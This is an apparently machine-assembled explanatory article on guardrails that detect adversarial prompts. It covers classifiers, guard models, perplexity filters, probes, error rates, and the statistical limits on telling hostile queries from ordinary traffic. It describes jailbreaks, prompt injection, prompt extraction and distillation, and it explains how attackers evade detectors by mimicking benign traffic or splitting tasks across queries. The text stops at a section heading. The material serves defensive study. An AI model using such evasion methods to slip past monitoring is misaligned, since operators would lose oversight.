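# Detecting adversarial prompts: what guardrails flag, and whether benign-looking queries can pass as ordinary traffic

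## Guardrails, adversarial prompts and ordinary traffic

A guardrail is a filter that scores an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks or escalates any that score above a threshold. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use guardrails in addition to training the models to refuse some requests. The filters look for adversarial prompts, which are written to make a system do or reveal what its operator forbids. Some are easy to recognise, such as a message ordering the model to ignore its rules, but others look like questions any customer might ask. To catch those, a filter has to distinguish them from ordinary traffic, which consists of the queries that real users send without hostile intent, in the proportions in which they send them.

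*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, treats a guardrail as a function that takes content and returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", a stock refusal replaces the model's answer. Under its definition, an attack succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model then produces the harmful answer despite its own training. A guardrail's detection rate therefore differs from the safety of the whole system, because the model may refuse some prompts that the guardrail allows.

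### Where a guardrail sits, and what follows a flag

The simplest place for a guardrail is in front of the model, where an input filter reads the prompt and can stop it before the operator uses computing power on an answer. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies each incoming request as safe or unsafe. An output filter instead reads the answer, either finished or partly written. Guardrails inside the model work on the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, often using a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers.

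Separate input and output filters miss attacks that are recognizable only when the prompt and answer are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such attacks on an earlier system at the AI company Anthropic. Some scattered a forbidden question through a long, innocent-looking text, while others had the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. To catch these attacks, the team built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt as the model generates its response. Hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query roughly halved. The second rate is uncertain because it rests on only two vulnerabilities. The two systems also protected different Claude models,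 though the team doubts that this affected the comparison much. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

Guardrails also differ in how much text they score at once. Wang and colleagues distinguish filters that work on single tokens (words or fragments of words), on a whole prompt or answer, and on a whole conversation.

A guardrail can flag a prompt without refusing it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter called Jev in two arrangements. When Jev only screened inputs, it blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of openly harmful requests, but also 24 harmless ones from XSTest, a test set whose harmless questions sound dangerous. The model refused three more of the harmless questions, so the filter caused 24 of the 27 wrongful refusals. In the other arrangement, Jev blocked only the highest-scoring prompts outright. When a prompt scored in a middle band,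 the model answered it and Jev then checked the answer.

Escalation of this kind is common because it saves money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) pairs a cheap probe with an expensive language model and uses two thresholds to decide which cases the expensive model must check. In one of Anthropic's designs, the cheap first stage passed about 10% of all traffic to a second classifier. That rate works well for sorting traffic, though a first stage that refused 10% of its users would be useless. Operators can also log a flag and act later. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists banning users and fixing the weakness among the possible responses.

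### What attackers are after

Some adversarial prompts, called jailbreaks, are written to get a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse, such as help with a weapon. Others are written to take control of the system's instructions. Developers usually place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's text, and the model receives both in a single stream with no separate channel for commands. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by adding text meant to replace the operator's instructions with the attacker's own. The text can come from the user, or from a web page or email that the model reads while working for somebody else. The security foundation OWASP again put prompt injection at the top of its list of LLM risks in August 2026, although recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains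 Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

Attackers may also want hidden text, such as the system prompt or private documents that the model can consult. The crudest method is to openly ask the system to repeat this text verbatim. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the system prompts for some combinations of model and test data. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that disclosure of sensitive information ranks second on the 2026 list and that exposure of hidden context has its own entry.

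The documents at risk usually belong to a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which keeps a collection of texts outside the model, such as a company's contracts or a hospital's guidelines. When a query arrives, a search component finds the most relevant passages, the system adds them to the model's input along with the query, and the model writes an answer based on them. Much of RAG's appeal is that the operator can update the collection without retraining anything. Users normally see only the answer, but every answer carries some information about the passages it was based on, so a patient attacker can reconstruct parts of the collection by asking harmless-sounding questions. Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to determine whether a particular document is in the collection.

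The remaining goal is to copy the model's abilities. In a distillation campaign, someone sends a great many queries, collects the answers and trains another model on them. NIST uses the related term "model extraction" more narrowly, for attempts to learn a model's architecture or internal parameters. Every query in a distillation campaign can be a proper one, such as a school mathematics problem or a routine programming task. The operator objects to the use of the answers to train another model.

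### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each prompt a score, which is higher the more the prompt resembles an attack. The operator picks a threshold and flags every prompt that scores above it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of choosing the threshold, which is to score a sample of benign prompts and set it where only a chosen fraction of them exceeds it. With 1,000 benign prompts and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score.

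A detector's true-positive rate (TPR), also called the detection rate or recall, is the share of adversarial prompts that it flags. If it flags 180 out of 200, the TPR is 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags. If it flags 10 out of 1,000, the FPR is 1%. An operating point is a threshold together with the TPR and FPR it produces.

Moving the threshold changes both rates in the same direction. Lowering it might let the detector above catch 97% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, while raising it might reduce those rates to 60% and 0.1%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the detector flags nothing to the point where it flags everything, and a detector that flags at random sits on the straight line between them.

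The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a random adversarial prompt scores above a random benign one. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign prompts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six attack-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a low FPR. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 benign prompts score above every attack and the other 980 score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.98, but at an FPR of 1% the threshold falls among those 20 benign prompts, so the detector catches no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found milder cases in practice, where detectors with excellent AUROCs missed most jailbreaks of some types. They recommend reporting the TPR at a stated low FPR. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) explain in *Towards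 a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that the FPR must be low because operators can block or review only a tiny fraction of their harmless traffic.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

How small that fraction must be depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 100 prompts in a million are adversarial and that a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 90 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign prompts, which is about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if *p* is the share of adversarial prompts in the traffic,

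share of alarms that are real = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and the TPR held at 90%, the FPR decides nearly everything:

| FPR | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

At an FPR of 1%, raising the TPR to 100% would add ten real alarms but leave the number of false ones at 10,000. The 0.05% row matches the share of production traffic that Cunningham and colleagues say their newest system flags.

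*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to computer security well before chatbots. Its first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, but most people guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, the frequency of the disease in the population. Axelsson then considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two break-ins that touch ten records each. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop looking at alarms well before they became that unreliable.

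That last step assumes a human reads every alarm. If a flag only triggers a second, better classifier, an operator can tolerate far more false alarms at the first stage, and the strict requirement applies to whatever finally refuses the user or calls in a reviewer. The result also depends on *p*, and the 1 in 10,000 used above is an illustration. If 1.75% of prompts were jailbreaks, about 62% of the alarms from the detector with a 90% TPR and a 1% FPR would be correct.

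### Odd queries, odd series and hostile senders

Claims about detection often mix up whether one query looks odd, whether a series of queries looks odd, and whether the sender means harm. A detector can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

Many filters measure, directly or indirectly, how unusual a single query is. Axelsson separates anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect, from signature detection, which looks for patterns listed in advance as undesirable. Anomaly detection can in principle catch new attacks, but many innocent people also write unusual prompts, in which they switch languages halfway through, change the subject abruptly or leave out much of what they mean. Both methods have little to detect when an attacker asks a commonplace question.

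Pramod and colleagues define a split task, which they call a decomposition attack, as a list of requests that together achieve a harmful goal although no single request does. The harmful examples in their benchmark have between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven. If a filter scores each part alone and passes it, that decision is arguably correct for that part. Detecting the whole attack takes a stateful monitor, which judges a query together with earlier ones. Judging queries together also changes the unit of the error rate from a single prompt to a series of prompts. If each prompt has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of innocent users who send 100 prompts will set off at least one.

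Purpose is even harder to determine, since the same words can serve different ends. A request to summarise the company's rules on dismissal may come from a new member of the personnel department or from someone copying the document collection piece by piece. In an injection attack through a web page or email, the person typing has no hostile purpose. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors that checked the content of the conversation did barely better than chance on such attacks, with an AUROC of 0.52, while monitors that checked the model's actions reached 0.99. Evidence about purpose often has to come from outside the text, such as from identity checks, which NIST suggests as a supplement to monitoring.

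### WildChat and ToxicChat

Any false positive rate (FPR) depends on whose benign prompts the researchers used. AI companies rarely share theirs, and much of the research uses two public collections of real prompts instead.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages, gathered from 204,736 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website to people who agreed to have their chats published. About 62% of a sample of the English conversations involved creative or assisted writing, and 7% involved coding. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 opening prompts that users sent to a demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in the spring of 2023. Four researchers labelled the prompts, using software to screen out those least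 likely to be toxic. They classed 7.10% of the prompts as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaks.

Neither collection is a clean sample of benign prompts. Zhao and colleagues counted about 9,800 uses of seven well-known jailbreak prompts in WildChat. At least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages, and both flagged 3.73%. A researcher who treats all of WildChat as benign will therefore count some real attacks as false alarms. These shares are also a poor guide to the base rate elsewhere. WildChat required no account, and its creators suspect that anonymity drew people with something to hide. They also expect that people in IT and users of the Reddit forums where the link circulated are overrepresented.

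Other gaps matter more for queries meant to pass as ordinary traffic. ToxicChat holds only first messages, over 99% of them in English, so it cannot show what an ordinary series of queries looks like. WildChat has whole conversations but identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses, which sometimes change in the middle of a chat. A later release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyzes it only up to September 2024 because of large spikes in apparently automated activity. Both collections come from general-purpose chatbots, mostly running models that are now old. Neither includes employees' queries to a company's documents through RAG, which a disguised probe of such a system would have to resemble.

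Even so, datasets of real user prompts are a far better test than prompts written for the purpose. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector, running on the model Llama-2, to flag 5% of a curated set of benign instructions. At the same threshold, it flagged 23.6% of the benign prompts from ToxicChat and 20.0% of those from WildChat. Companies can also test on their own traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured wrongful refusals on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from users of Anthropic's Claude.ai, a sample that outside researchers cannot examine.

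## The signals that guardrails read

A guardrail reduces a prompt to a number or a label, using its wording, another language model's verdict, the predictability of the text, or the activations inside the model that is about to answer. The earlier request to summarise a company's rules on dismissal may come from a new employee or from someone copying the document collection. A detector can flag this request only if its score responds to the words or to their effects inside the model.

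### Text classifiers

Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's current detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, is a small language model with a classification layer on top. It belongs to the BERT type, an older design that reads text but does not write it. Its two versions have 22 million and 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The classifier splits the prompt into tokens, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through layers that adjust each one to its context. The last layer produces two numbers, *b* for "benign" and *m* for "malicious", and a standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

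score = exp(*m*) / (exp(*m*) + exp(*b*)).

If *b* is 2 and *m* is −1, the score is about 0.05. In an example on Meta's *prompt guard* page, a harmless greeting scores 0.001.

Training adjusts the parameters so that malicious examples score high and benign ones low. According to Hugging Face's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a copy of Meta's description, the benign examples came from web text and from ordinary prompts and instructions for language models. The malicious ones were injections and jailbreaks from public collections, injections that Meta generated, and attacks that testers had tried on earlier versions. Meta also modified the training objective with a technique from research on recognising unfamiliar inputs. The first Prompt Guard had three labels, benign, injection and jailbreak, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*. The second has only "benign" and "malicious".

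Such a classifier learns whatever features separate the two sets of training examples, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions or stock phrases from well-known jailbreaks. A prompt with these features scores high, and the request about dismissal has none of them. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends further training on data from the operator's own application, which can teach the classifier what normal queries look like there. This training cannot help when an honest employee and a thief send the same sentence, because the same text would appear in the training set with opposite labels.

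### Guard models

Guard models are larger and write their verdict in words. Meta built the first Llama Guard in 2023 by fine-tuning its 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 (training it further for a narrower task). *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 training examples for this first version and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard model.

A guard model typically receives a policy, the conversation and a required answer format, and generates a short verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of the word "unsafe" can serve as a score. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) used this probability as the first Llama Guard's score in *GradSafe*.

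Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as its latest safeguard model. It classifies text and images as "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories that unsafe content violates. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of the model card, lists fourteen categories, including violent crimes, hate, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. A prompt scores high only if it touches on one of them. The privacy category covers sensitive personal information and the intellectual property category covers third-party rights, so a company's own rules on dismissal fall under neither. The card refers operators to Prompt Guard 2 for attacks on the instructions themselves.

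Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a narrow jailbreak category, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines as content that "explicitly attempts to override the model's system prompt or model conditioning". The other eight categories concern harmful subjects. The training data contains over 1.19 million examples, and much of it came from language models that wrote prompts for each category. For explosives, the team had a model write prompts using words from a list, such as "bomb" and "TNT". That teaches a guard to react to particular words, so the team also generated pairs of similar sentences with opposite labels, such as one asking how to make a bomb and another asking how to make a cake. Several Qwen models then voted on labels for the examples that had none.

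Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for prompts whose safety depends on the application. To find examples, the team split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, so that one was stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the other half, and prompts that the two models labelled differently became "controversial". An operator can run the guard in strict mode, which treats these prompts as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats them as safe.

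IBM's Granite Guardian, now at version 4.1, applies one criterion at a time. The operator selects a criterion, such as violence or jailbreaking, or writes a new one, and the model outputs "yes" or "no". IBM trained the model family on answers that paid annotators had labelled for different risks, plus synthetic examples of jailbreaks and other problems. One demonstration prompt tells the model to play a doctor who makes mean comments and then to diagnose a headache. Granite Guardian outputs "yes" for jailbreaking, evidently because of the role-play. IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* also describes a risk score and recommends review for scores between 0.4 and 0.7 and flagging or restriction for scores of 0.8 or higher.

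Granite Guardian also has criteria for RAG systems, but they check for mistakes. "Groundedness", for instance, tests whether the answer agrees with the retrieved documents, so an answer that accurately repeats a confidential page passes.

Some guards score an answer while the model is still writing it. One version of Qwen3Guard adds a small classifier that gives a verdict at each token, so an operator needs a rule for combining the verdicts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard whose base version flags an answer if any single token scores at least 0.91 or if three in a row score at least 0.86. The second condition catches runs of fairly high scores in which no token reaches 0.91.

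All these models depend on their training examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a guardrail, trained on about 200,000 records, that the security company Sangfor put into production in March 2026. Over the next three months, monitoring found threats getting past it. Three that the researchers selected put harmful requests into an unfamiliar form: classical Chinese, role-play or mathematical notation. Three more involved subjects missing from the training data, such as help with gambling. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that ten public guard models all did worse on newly written prompts than on published ones, and suspects that some had seen the published ones in training.

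Companies also sell guardrails as online services. *BELLS-O* (2026) evaluates Lakera Guard and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, among other systems. Customers usually see only the scores or verdicts. When Xie and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service in 2024, it returned a probability for each of 11 kinds of harmful content, and they used the highest as the overall score. A prompt therefore scored high only if it resembled at least one of those kinds.

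### General models as judges

An operator can also skip the training and have a general-purpose model judge each prompt. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short instruction to assess the user's prompt and answer only "safe" or "unsafe". *BELLS-O* uses newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as guardrails. A written policy replaces labelled examples, so the operator can add a rule by adding a sentence to the policy.

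A judge of this kind can respond to the purpose of a prompt as well as its vocabulary, which helps with harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls these pseudo-malicious prompts. In one of its examples, a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods in order to look out for them. The word "shoplifting" may set off a keyword detector, while a judge can take the stated reason into account. But the judge has to infer the purpose from the text it receives, so a policy that forbids copying the document collection gives it no grounds for refusing one question about dismissal.

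Some recent guardrails generate an argument before the verdict. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object that earlier versions learned from one-sided arguments. Their developers often gave a larger model both the prompt and the correct label and had it justify the label. The alternative that Islam and colleagues built, ARBITER, works in four steps:

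1. It writes the strongest case that the prompt is harmless.
2. It writes the strongest case that the prompt is harmful.
3. It compares the two and picks the one that the prompt supports better.
4. It gives a label and, for an unsafe prompt, quotes the words that led to it.

The usual way to train such a model is to average the error over all tokens, which gives a one-token label a weight of only 1/301 if the argument is 300 tokens long. ARBITER's training instead averages the error separately within the argument, the label, the quoted evidence and the formatting, then adds the averages using chosen weights. A mistake in the label therefore counts heavily however long the argument is.

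The quoted words matter because a model's written reasoning may sound plausible without being the real basis of its decision. Islam and colleagues can test whether the verdict depends on the quoted evidence. For the request about dismissal, the second step could still produce a story about a thief, but the third should reject that story because no phrase in the prompt supports it.

Reasoning takes time and computing power because the guardrail has to generate the argument before it can decide. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* describes a choice between a quick yes or no and a full written analysis.

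### Perplexity

Perplexity filters were an early response to suffix attacks, in which software searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply and appends it to a harmful request. The result often looks like random characters and word fragments. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

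Suppose a prompt has 90 tokens of normal English, each with a probability of 1 in 10, followed by a ten-token suffix in which each token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The normal part has a perplexity of 10 and the suffix 10,000. Because perplexity averages the logarithms of the probabilities, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 20, and plenty of innocent prompts would score as high.

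The windowed version solves this by splitting the prompt into short windows, computing the perplexity of each and using the highest. With ten-token windows, the prompt above scores 10,000. Shorter windows also make the filter more sensitive to harmless oddities, such as a serial number, a line of code or a badly misspelled name.

Perplexity does not indicate what is being requested, so a plainly worded request for a weapon can score as low as one for a recipe. Role-play and persuasion prompts are usually fluent, and attackers often have language models write their prompts, which tends to produce text that other language models rate as probable. The request about dismissal would score low for the same reason. Tehabsim and colleagues now use windowed perplexity as a baseline and regard it as a supplement to other detectors, because it still catches some suffixes that those detectors miss.

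### Probes and gradients

Other detectors read the hidden states of the model that will answer the prompt. A hidden state is the vector that a layer of the model produces for a token, and a large language model often has around 30 layers. The last token's hidden state is particularly useful because the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer, so it has to summarise the prompt. Customers who use the model through an online service can't read these vectors, because that requires running the model themselves.

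A linear probe turns one hidden state into a score. It multiplies each number in the vector **h** by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*))).

Tehabsim and colleagues trained their probe on the hidden states of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. They repeatedly held back a fifth of the prompts to test which layer best separated the two groups, then trained the final probe on that layer. The malicious prompts came from three collections of harmful requests, while most of the benign ones were routine instructions. The probe therefore learns the direction in which harmful requests differ from routine instructions, and prompts far along that direction score high. The examples included no polite questions used to copy documents, so nothing in the training raises the score of such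 a question.

GradSafe, the detector that Xie and colleagues proposed, measures how the model would have to change to comply with a prompt. It attaches the reply "Sure" to the prompt and computes the loss, which is higher when the model assigns that reply a lower probability. It then computes the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each parameter would change the loss. Xie and colleagues observed that harmful prompts produce similar gradients in certain parts of the model, while harmless prompts produce different ones.

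To find those parts, GradSafe uses only two harmful and two harmless prompts. It cuts the gradients of a Llama-2 model into about 2.5 million slices and averages the two harmful prompts' gradients in each slice to form a reference. It then compares all four prompts with the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. GradSafe keeps the slices in which the harmful prompts' average similarity exceeds the harmless prompts' by more than 1, about 8% of the total. A new prompt's score is its average similarity to the reference over these slices, and the standard threshold is 0.25.

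A plausible explanation is that safety training has made "Sure" an unlikely reply to harmful requests, and that making it likely again takes a similar adjustment each time. "Sure" is already a natural reply to a request to summarise the rules on dismissal, so there is no reason to expect its gradient to resemble the reference, whoever sent the request.

### Signs of an approaching refusal

*HiddenDetect* (2025) checks whether a model is inclined to refuse. Jiang, Gao and colleagues designed it for models that read images and text, but it also works on text alone. They first collected words that a model uses when it declines harmful requests, such as "sorry" and "cannot". To find more, they used the model's output layer, which normally converts the final hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and applied it to earlier layers as well. They added any refusal word that ranked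 among the top five at any layer.

The list becomes a vector **r** with a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for every other word. For a new prompt, HiddenDetect converts the last token's hidden state at layer *l* into vocabulary scores **h**ₗ and computes

*F*ₗ = (**h**ₗ · **r**) / (‖**h**ₗ‖ ‖**r**‖),

which is their cosine similarity. A small set of safe and unsafe prompts shows at which layers *F* differs most between the two kinds. The final score is the area under the curve of *F* across those layers.

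The score rises as the model moves towards refusal words, so it tends to miss the harmful prompts that the model itself misses. Jiang and colleagues found that indirect phrasing weakened the refusal signal and delayed its peak to later layers, and that attacks succeeded more often when the peak came late. A question that the model has no reason to refuse produces little signal.

JBShield, another detector of this type, compares each prompt with two reference vectors. *HE-Guardrail* describes one as capturing how harmful prompts differ from benign ones, and the other as capturing how jailbreaks differ from plain harmful prompts. JBShield flags a prompt only if it is sufficiently similar to both, so it does not flag harmless role-play with no toxic content or any query whose wording is innocent on its own.

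### Rank trajectories

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), from Zhang and colleagues, tracks a prompt's hidden states through all the model's layers. It is based on the idea that a jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text that gets the model to comply. The jailbreak's hidden states should resemble those of harmful requests in the early and middle layers, then drift towards those of benign prompts in later layers. A benign prompt's hidden states should resemble those of other benign prompts throughout.

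MTK keeps a reference bank of 800 benign and 800 openly harmful prompts. A quarter of the benign ones are pseudo-malicious, so that sensitive vocabulary alone does not look abnormal. At each layer, MTK sorts the whole bank by distance from the new prompt's hidden state and finds the ten nearest benign references. The average of their positions in the sorted list is the prompt's rank at that layer. Tehabsim and colleagues rewrite this as

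rank = (*k* + 1)/2 + (1/*k*) × Σ *m*ⱼ,

where *k* is the number of benign neighbours used and *m*ⱼ is the number of harmful references that come before the *j*-th of them. Take *k* = 3 and suppose the nearest references are, in order, benign, harmful, benign, harmful, harmful, benign. The benign ones stand at positions 1, 3 and 6, so the rank is 10/3, or about 3.3. The formula gives the same result, 2 + (0 + 1 + 3)/3. With no harmful references in between, the rank would be 2, the lowest possible.

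A model with 32 layers yields up to 32 such ranks, which form the trajectory. MTK passes the trajectory to an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers that uses many random decision trees, fitted here only to the trajectories of benign prompts. Each tree repeatedly picks a layer and a cut-off rank at random and splits the data there. An unusual trajectory ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, so the anomaly score is higher when the average number of splits across the trees is lower.

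The score rises when the ranks follow a pattern that is rare among benign prompts, but it does not necessarily rise with the number of harmful neighbours. Tehabsim and colleagues examined one family of suffix attacks whose prompts had fewer harmful neighbours than benign prompts did on three of four models. In principle, a forest can flag a trajectory for having unusually few harmful neighbours.

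### Known attacks and departures from the ordinary

Axelsson's distinction between signature and anomaly detection applies imperfectly to these methods. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case of matching known attacks, a system that compares each prompt with the three most similar jailbreaks in its store. If a prompt passes, the system checks it against summaries of attack strategies taken from research papers. This second check can catch new wording of an old idea. When the output filter catches an attack that the input filter missed, the system adds the prompt to the store.

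Prompt Guard 2, the guard models and linear probes also check for resemblance to known attacks or kinds of harm, but they encode these in their parameters instead of a list. GradSafe compares gradients with those of known harmful prompts, and HiddenDetect compares hidden states with the model's known refusal pattern. A general model used as a judge fits this pattern less well because it works from a written description of what the operator forbids.

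Perplexity filters measure how far a prompt departs from ordinary text and need no examples of attacks. MTK also needs no jailbreaks at any stage, and its forest learns only what benign trajectories look like, but half of its reference bank consists of harmful requests.

Anomaly detectors depend heavily on whose prompts they treat as normal. In the configuration that Tehabsim and colleagues examined, most of MTK's benign references came from two public collections of general instructions. Compared with those references, questions about one company's personnel rules may look unusual even if employees ask them every day. An operator could correct this by adding employees' queries to the references and refitting the forest, but the same questions would then look just as normal coming from a thief.

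## What can be proved about telling hostile queries from ordinary ones

A detector that reads only the sentence it is sent must treat an employee and a thief alike when they send the same one. Several theorems extend this to queries that are similar but not identical, to long series of queries, to filters with much less computing power than the model they protect, and to tasks that an attacker splits between accounts. Each theorem depends on assumptions, and an operator can often change at least one of them.

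### The limit on judging one query

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an ordinary user's query is *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that an attacker's query is *x*. A detector that judges single queries is in effect a list of queries to flag. Its FPR is the total of *P*(*x*) over that list and its TPR is the total of *Q*(*x*), so

TPR − FPR = Σ (*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)), summed over the flagged queries.

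Flagging a query raises the difference between TPR and FPR only if attackers send that query more often than ordinary users do, so the difference is largest when the detector flags exactly those queries. Statisticians call this maximum the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no query in common. No detector's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than this distance. Flagging some queries at random does not help, because the resulting difference is only an average of the differences from fixed lists of flagged queries.

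Suppose ordinary users of a company's document system ask about holidays 50% of the time, pay 30% and dismissal 20%, while an attacker asks about them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The best detector flags every question about dismissal. It flags 30% of the attacker's queries and 20% of ordinary users' queries, and the difference of 0.10 is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

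A careful attacker may get much closer than that. At a distance of 0.02, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.52, and a detector with an FPR of 1% has a TPR of at most 3%. If one query in 10,000 is hostile, at most about three in 10,000 of that detector's alarms are real.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use the same fact to study hidden radio transmissions. In their version, the false alarm rate and missed detection rate of the best possible test add up to 1 minus the total variation distance.

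The bound covers perplexity filters, guard models and probes alike, since all of them compute their scores from the query.

Nobody knows *P* and *Q* exactly for real traffic, but test results give a minimum for the distance between them. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% shows that the distance is at least 0.89 for the attacks and benign prompts in that test. A detector's failure is only weak evidence that the distance is small, since a better detector might succeed.

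Defenders can overcome this bound by giving the detector more than the query. If it also receives the sender's department, account age or earlier queries, *P* and *Q* become distributions over the query and that added information together. The distance between them cannot shrink and may grow a lot. For example, a request for forty supplier contracts may be routine from the legal department but very rare from a new sales trainee.

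### How evidence builds up over many queries

A difference too small to detect in one query can become obvious over thousands. Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for a long series, so researchers often use relative entropy instead:

*D* = Σ *Q*(*x*) ln(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)).

The logarithm is the evidence that query *x* provides. It is positive if attackers send the query more often than ordinary users do, and negative if less often. *D* is the average evidence from one hostile query. In the example above, the evidence is ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, for a question about dismissal, 0 for one about pay, and −0.22 for one about holidays. The average over the attacker's mix of questions is 0.032.

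Bash and colleagues use two properties of relative entropy. It adds across independent queries, so if it is *D* for one query, it is *nD* for *n* queries. It also limits the total variation distance between series of hostile and ordinary queries to at most √(*nD*/2). For ten queries in the example, that maximum is 0.40.

A monitor can keep a running total of the evidence and raise an alarm when it reaches ln(1/α), where α is the probability of a false alarm that the operator accepts. For an α of 1%, the alarm level is 4.6. Each hostile query adds *D* on average, so the alarm comes after about

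ln(1/α) / *D*

queries, or roughly 140 in the example. The statistician Abraham Wald analysed this procedure in the 1940s. He and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applies the formula to distillation campaigns, scoring each week's traffic instead of a single query. An attacker who imitates ordinary users well enough to halve *D* doubles the time to detection, but stays detectable as long as *D* is above zero. Even the attacker at a distance of 0.02, who is nearly undetectable from any one query, has a *D* of at least 0.0008. An ideal monitor would therefore need no more than about 5,800 hostile queries on average to detect this attacker.

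Real monitors fall short of this ideal because they do not know *Q*. Khilar suggests comparing each week's score with past scores, which controls the false-alarm rate but limits how much evidence one week can add. With 320 past windows, the limit is about 2.24, so even a blatant campaign takes about three weeks to reach 4.6. If the monitor is also unsure what ordinary traffic looks like, *D* has to be the gap between the campaign and the most similar behaviour that could still be benign, which is smaller.

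The formula also assumes that the monitor can identify which queries come from the same attacker and that the attacker keeps sending them. An attacker who needs only fifty answers may finish well before the total reaches the alarm level. Defenders can detect an attacker sooner by linking accounts, so that more of the attacker's queries count toward one total, or by recording features that increase *D*.

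### Campaigns with honest look-alikes

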